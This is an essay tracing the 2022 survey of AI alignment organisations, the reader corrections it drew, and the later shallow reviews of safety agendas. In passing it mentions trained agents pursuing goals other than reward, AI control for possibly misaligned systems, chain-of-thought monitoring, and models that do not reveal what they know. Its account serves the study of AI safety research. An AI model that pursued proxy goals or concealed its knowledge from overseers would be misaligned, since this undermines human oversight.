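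However, Larsen and Lifland had promised to explain why people did their research as well as what it was. A result about a present-day image classifier needs a further argument to connect it to AGI. If the researcher has not made that argument, the survey's writer has to invent it and may get it wrong.

Other commenters faulted both sides. One said that academics would find it just as hard to digest the many blog posts on the Alignment Forum. Another had heard academics dismiss the forums as an echo chamber that nobody else reads, and suspected that each community blamed the other for its own lack of familiarity. In another reply, a commenter objected to any suggestion that the professors were obscure, since all of them had over 1,000 citations and half had over 10,000.

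Larsen and Lifland added entries for the labs but kept motivation as a criterion for inclusion. They explain in the last version that they left groups out either because they knew too little about them or because they "weren't aware that it was aimed at reducing x-risk from AI". The new entries are also thin in places, as Larsen guesses at Krueger's motivation and declines to judge Bowman's research because he doesn't understand it well enough.

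### Reward, goals and ethics

Researchers also corrected the first version for crediting shard theory, Team Shard's account of how training gives a system its values, with the insight that "reward is not the optimization target".

In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward for what it does, and training adjusts the network to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. The trained agent's goal may not be reward itself but something else that happened to earn reward during training, as with the agent in Krueger's cheese maze. Larsen's example was people, whose brains have reward circuitry that shapes what they care about, but who do not generally set out to stimulate it as much as possible.

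If this is right, developers should choose rewards based on the values those rewards will teach an AI, rather than look for a reward that would be safe for it to maximise without limit.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote *AI 2027* with Larsen and Lifland, thought it a bit unfair to give shard theory the credit. He said "savvy people" had known this for at least five years, and probably closer to ten. Krueger asked whether anyone had established it. Kokotajlo conceded that nothing on the topic was rigorous by a strict enough standard, but suggested the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and others, and a recent talk by Hubinger. Neither met Krueger's criteria. Steven Byrnes also joined the discussion, which turned to whether people were confusing several claims that shared one slogan. Krueger replied that careful definitions were a basic part of rigorous work, and that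 this work lacked them.

Larsen added a note that the insight was not new, though shard theory had made it clearer. Larsen did not qualify the claim, so Krueger's doubt does not appear in the post. The maze example shows that a trained agent need not pursue reward, but not that a much more capable system that understands how its training works would never do so. Larsen also relied on the slogan to criticise Aligned AI, but the weaker claim is enough for that criticism.

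Byrnes also commented on Aligned AI's plan. Larsen thought the plan might work for an AI that plans with an explicit model of the world, because developers could give such an AI a goal directly. Byrnes already expected AGI to be of that kind, but still could not see how the whole plan fit together. Stuart Armstrong had told him that there was a great answer, but it was not yet public.

Shah's question about ethics led to a clearer edit. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of mind will form similar concepts, such as "tree" or "person". Larsen had written that the hypothesis was almost certainly false for ethics, because otherwise a form of moral realism would be true. Shah did not follow this reasoning. Larsen had meant a different question, which was whether sufficiently intelligent agents converge on the same goals.

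Shah pointed out that the hypothesis, applied to ethics, would only mean that an AI has a concept of ethics similar to the human one, not that the AI is motivated by it. An AI could predict very accurately which acts people would call cruel, and not care. The last version replaces Larsen's sentence with the suggestion that "a very strong form" of the hypothesis might hold for goals too, if, for example, repeated prisoner's dilemmas favour cooperation everywhere.

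The entry on Truthful AI, a project to develop standards and methods for AI systems that do not lie, also gained a clarification. A commenter had objected that its authors did not see it as a solution to alignment. According to the added note, Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the project's leaders, described the aim as making society better at solving hard problems, including alignment. Larsen remained confused about how the project would do that.

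### The odds for Ought

Ought wanted developers to supervise the steps an AI takes to reach an answer, instead of rewarding only the result. Lifland thought this could prevent a catastrophe only if three things happened. Systems built this way would have to compete with ordinary training for AGI, which Lifland gave a 10% chance. They would then have to be substantially more aligned and no less capable (3%), and Ought would have to build AGI itself or strongly influence whoever did (1%). Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so the chance of all three is 10% × 3% × 1%, or 0.003%.

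Krakovna questioned the last step because every alignment group has to influence the organisation that builds AGI. Even DeepMind's own researchers have to convince the rest of DeepMind to adopt their work. She proposed 50% × 20%, or 10%, for this step, and Lifland changed his estimate to about 5%.

| Chance that Ought builds AGI or influences its builder | Chance of all three steps |
|---|---|
| 1% (Lifland, as published) | 0.003% |
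| 5% (Lifland, after the exchange) | 0.015% |
| 10% (Krakovna) | 0.03% |
| 100% | 0.3% |

The last row, added here for comparison, shows that the plan would look likely only if most of the disagreement were about the first two steps. Still, the fivefold increase matters to a donor. Lifland had valued the plan at $17 million to $167 million, using a proposal for a fund to reduce existential risk and assuming a 50% risk from AI. On the same assumptions, the revised estimate would make the plan worth about $85 million to $835 million.

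Shah's later experience partly supports both of them. In a summary of an interview by Robert Wiblin, Shah says the bottleneck at Google DeepMind is getting obviously useful safety measures adopted inside a complicated organisation. This was Krakovna's point about insiders. But Shah also thinks company safety teams are probably the biggest technical influence on whether AI systems are safe, which is a reason to give an outside group like Ought lower odds.

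The post still contains the 0.003% figure, and in effect the audio version does too. One listener praised the narrator for going back to explain what each of the three percentages referred to.

### Objections that left the text unchanged

Jan Brauner wrote that Anthropic was also working on inner alignment but had not yet published the results, and that research on human feedback had purposes beyond outer alignment. The table still lists Anthropic's problem as outer alignment for language models, with a question mark, and the entry does not mention the unpublished work. The omission matters because Larsen's main complaint about Anthropic's training was that it avoided the core problems. As outsiders, Larsen and Lifland could not assess unpublished research, but they could have mentioned Anthropic's, as they did DeepMind's.

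Roman Leventov pointed out that the survey had left out the Alignment of Complex Systems group. The last version links to the group among the other organisations but doesn't give it its own entry.

Another reader challenged one of Larsen's reasons for having a low opinion of CLR, that suffering on a vast scale was too unlikely, compared with existential catastrophe, to be worth prioritising. The reader replied that even a risk 70 times less likely could matter more if the outcome were several orders of magnitude worse. On Lifland's figures, 45% for existential catastrophe and 5% for vast suffering, the suffering would only have to be more than nine times worse. Larsen did not change the comparison. The entry's other argument, that CLR's theoretical research was unlikely to help, supports Larsen's conclusion better, and the reader's point about severity does not address it.

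## How did the shallow reviews take over its task?

LessWrong featured the 2022 survey on 13 September 2022, once the edits had slowed. People used it for teaching, and Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, reviewed it in January 2024. Readers also asked for an update or a living document, but Larsen said he would probably not produce one. In September 2022 he and Akash Wasil published a companion piece, the "Alignment Org Cheat Sheet", but it soon became outdated too.

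By the end of 2023 the survey was badly out of date. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a new alignment team, and Conjecture had changed its plan. In *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (November 2023), Gavin Leech and colleagues tried to list every active research agenda. They have since repeated the exercise twice.

### The link to the 2022 survey

Leech and colleagues began by complaining that existing maps of the field were "mostly too old to guide you". They presumably included the 2022 survey, then 15 months old, but did not single it out. The only earlier work they contrasted with their own was Larks's yearly reviews for donors.

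The 2022 survey appears in an appendix called "Prior enumerations", which Leech and colleagues also published separately as part of *Appendices to the live agendas*. In this list of about 30 items, its entry reads "Larsen (2022)", without Lifland's name or any comment. The cheat sheet is listed separately as "Akash and Larsen (2022)".

Leech and colleagues knew about the survey, but nothing they wrote suggests that they modelled their review on it. Both the survey and the review give staff estimates and explain why people think their work will help, but most surveys of a research field would do that. The shallow reviews took over the survey's task by doing a similar job more often.

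### Four surveys compared

The second review, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, came out in December 2024. Arb Research, Leech's research organisation, published the third in December 2025.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | organisation, lab or project | agenda, plus some organisations | agenda, plus some organisations | agenda, plus the large AI companies |
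| Selection rule | groups the authors knew about and believed were trying to reduce existential risk | anything Leech had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on | whatever seemed relevant to the reviewers | technical safety work from the year to 30 November 2025 |
| Effort | about 75 hours in all | not stated | about one hour an entry | about two hours an entry |
| Sources | published work, private notes, comments | public documents, some private correspondence | public information, including forum posts and conference papers | public information, including over 3,000 links gathered partly by software |
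| Criticism | the authors' own opinions | links to other people's critiques | links to other people's critiques | links to other people's critiques |
| Funding | not stated | none | small donors and Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving, the renamed Open Philanthropy |
| Format | one post | post and appendices, about 200 links | post and spreadsheet, about 300 links | post, spreadsheet, website and public code, about 800 links |

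Larsen and Lifland spent about three hours on each entry, longer than the later reviewers did. But the 2025 review covers about 70 agendas, so at about two hours each, its entries alone would have taken around 140 hours.

The four surveys also cover different fields. Leech wanted to write only about alignment, but people pointed out that this would exclude most of the work, including evaluations and much of interpretability. The three reviews therefore cover technical AI safety more broadly, but leave out policy and governance.

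The biggest loss from the 2022 survey is its opinions. The 2024 reviewers wrote that they "don't comment on quality", and most entries have a line of links to critiques instead. Readers can find the arguments against an agenda quickly, but have to weigh them on their own. One reader had opposed doing the 2024 review because its length alone might make people think there had been a lot of progress. The reviewers disagreed, but warned that activity is not the same as progress.

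A commenter on the 2023 review suggested instead surveying the whole field from one openly opinionated viewpoint, to show which assumptions each agenda depended on and where researchers who seemed to disagree were only using different words. Another commenter had written opinions of other people's agendas about three times, spending something like 100 hours on each. Larsen and Lifland had judged nearly 24 groups in less time than that, which is a good reason to treat their opinions as first impressions. The second commenter's experience helps explain why nobody has produced the deeper survey.

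The reviews still try to explain why people do their research. Most entries have a "theory of change", a short account of how the work is supposed to make AI safer. Sometimes the reviewers had to supply it themselves. For the largest agenda, which trains models to give better outputs through methods such as RLHF, they listed assumptions that its researchers would seem to need, such as that useful abilities are harder to achieve than alignment, and labelled them "imputed". Larsen had the same problem with the university labs, but readers can at least see from the label that the reasoning is the reviewers' own.

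In the 2024 review, the reviewers also began to classify agendas by the kind of work involved and by how hard alignment would have to be for the work to matter. Larsen and Lifland's appendix had sorted groups in much the same way, but the reviewers took their version from the researcher Richard Ngo.

### Agendas instead of organisations

DeepMind had been an awkward fit for the 2022 survey. The 2023 review has an entry for DeepMind's general alignment work and also lists its researchers under evaluations, interpretability, scalable oversight and causal models of agents. Readers interested in one of these topics can therefore see DeepMind's work beside that of other researchers.

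The disadvantage is that the staff figures don't add up to a reliable total. Activation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by editing its internal activity, has two entries in 2023, with estimates of about 15 and 20 people, and both name Alex Turner and Andy Zou. The entry on training models to give better outputs has roughly 1,000 people, four times the total for the 2022 survey, because it includes teams across the AI industry. The 2025 figure for similar work is over 500 "in some sense". The work is unlikely to have halved in two years, and both figures are loose guesses about a group with no clear boundary.

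The 2024 reviewers called an agenda "an odd unit". One agenda can involve several teams, one researcher can work on several agendas, and exploratory research often has no written agenda. The reviewers also noticed that much of the most interesting work had ended up under "miscellaneous". Arb Research kept the same unit in 2025 but replaced the main categories. The top level now separates methods that treat a model as a black box from methods that look inside it, and evaluations have their own section. Anyone comparing the reviews has to match entries by content, since the headings change.

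Listing agendas also makes it possible to record which ideas people have given up, and each review has a "graveyard" for these. John Wentworth's selection theorems had an entry in 2022, but by 2023 they were in the graveyard, followed by two question marks. Wentworth had an entry for natural abstractions in the 2023 review, so a list of organisations would probably have shown only that Wentworth was still working.

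The graveyard is less useful than it could be. Leech and colleagues had complained that nobody knew "what is abandoned and why", but their list rarely gives a reason. Some entries were also premature. In 2023 the graveyard included debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides to help a person judge, with a note that it now went by other names. In 2025 debate was listed under its own name again, with six publications.

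### Corrections from readers

Leech guessed that the first review contained more than ten inaccurate claims and encouraged people to point them out. Many did. For example, someone on Vanessa Kosoy's project reported that it had about two full-time staff, not three to six, and the entry now lists two.

Funding was harder to report accurately. One researcher was surprised to read about a grant from Lightspeed, a funder that had turned the project down. The reviewers had relied on a public list of recommended grants. The researcher later heard that the grant would probably arrive because a donor had added money. The 2024 review still tried to show who had funded what, though the reviewers admitted that this was hard. They stopped collating the figures in 2025.

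Steven Byrnes, who had an entry in the 2022 survey, had to correct the reviewers twice. In 2023 they described him as doing research he had never done, and Leech promised him a proper section in the main post. A year later the section was missing, and the reviewers restored it after he commented. His work was easy to find, so the reviewers probably missed less prominent researchers too.

Coverage of academics was again weak. One reader thought the 2023 review reinforced the LessWrong "bubble", and pointed to 16 university projects with grants from the US National Science Foundation. Leech replied that only one of the researchers, Sharon Li, seemed to be doing work relevant to AGI. The next review had an entry for the grant programme that named Li among others. The reviewers had also begun searching conferences and preprints for work that never appeared on the forums. In 2025 they searched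 for papers that mentioned AI alignment or safety, and for everything by about 120 known researchers.

Larsen and Lifland published their survey first and let commenters find the mistakes. Before publishing the 2025 shallow review, Arb Research asked ten friends in the field to read the draft and about 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

Readers kept asking for a living document. In 2023 they proposed a wiki, or a set of documents that researchers would maintain themselves. When LessWrong featured the 2023 review, the curator wanted one like it every few months. In 2024 a reader suggested a public repository that anyone could propose changes to. The 2025 review has a searchable website and a repository with its data and code, but it is still an annual snapshot. It estimates that the field is growing by about 20% a year and expects that compiling the list by hand will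 eventually stop making sense, even with help from language models.

### What became of the 2022 entries

Eight of the 2022 entries have staff figures that can be followed, with some care, into the next two reviews.

| Entry | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 20–25 | about 40 | not given |
| Anthropic | about 35 | about 60 | 10–50 |
| FAR | 9 | 10 | 25 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 5–10 | 15 | 10–50 |
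| David Krueger's lab | 7 | 12 | 1–10 |
| Conjecture | about 20 | about 11 | 1–10 |
| Redwood Research | 12–15 | about 10 | 9 |
| Team Shard | 4–6 | 4 | 1–10 |

DeepMind's alignment staff seems to have grown by 60 to 100% in a little over a year, though the reviewers may have counted different teams. Krueger's figure for 2022 counts students, while the next one counts full-time equivalents. Anthropic's apparent fall in 2024 isn't real, because that entry covers only some of its safety staff and the rest appear under other agendas. The later figures for Conjecture and Redwood each cover one agenda, not the whole organisation. FAR's growth is more convincing because its income rose too, from about $1.5 million in 2022 to over $10 million in announced funding for 2023 and 2024.

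The 2024 graveyard includes FHI and MIRI's agent foundations programme, but some of their research continued without them. FHI's work on causal models went on, partly at DeepMind, and Kosoy found other funders for the theory that the 2022 survey had listed under MIRI. The graveyard also includes Krueger's Cambridge lab, but only because he had moved to Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The same review has an entry for his group there.

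Other organisations changed direction. Most of Ought's staff moved to a new company, Elicit, named after the research assistant they had been building. Elicit still hoped to promote supervising an AI's reasoning steps. Conjecture turned to "cognitive emulation", which would limit AI systems to imitating parts of human reasoning so that they stay within familiar bounds. By 2024 it was building programming tools for this. Redwood moved to AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Encultured had a full entry in 2022, but the 2023 appendix lists it with only the words "making a game".

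In 2023, OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research belonged to its Superalignment team, which had about 30 people and an estimated $100 million in computing power. A year later the graveyard listed the team's name, along with many people who had left the company. A reader objected that the team itself had gone, not just its name. One of the reviewers answered that another OpenAI group was continuing relevant work, and the reader agreed that the agenda was alive in the wider field. In 2025 Arb Research found no named successor to the team and no public alignment agenda at OpenAI.

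Some small entries did better than the organisations around them. Tamera Lanham's summer project on reading a model's written reasoning became an Anthropic agenda in 2023. The next review listed it among agendas with no public output that year, so it looked nearly abandoned. In 2025 chain-of-thought monitoring had its own entry, with 17 publications by researchers at several organisations. ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge has split into two lines of research. ARC now tries to formalise explanations of what networks do, to predict when an unusual input will cause extreme behaviour. Other researchers run experiments to extract what models know but do not reveal.

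Leech wrote in 2023 that the field's active agendas had changed completely in the previous five years, and planned to check again in 2028. Turnover since the 2022 survey has been slower. Byrnes's work on brain-like AGI, Kosoy's theory, natural abstractions and CHAI's approach to learning what people want all still had entries at the end of 2025.
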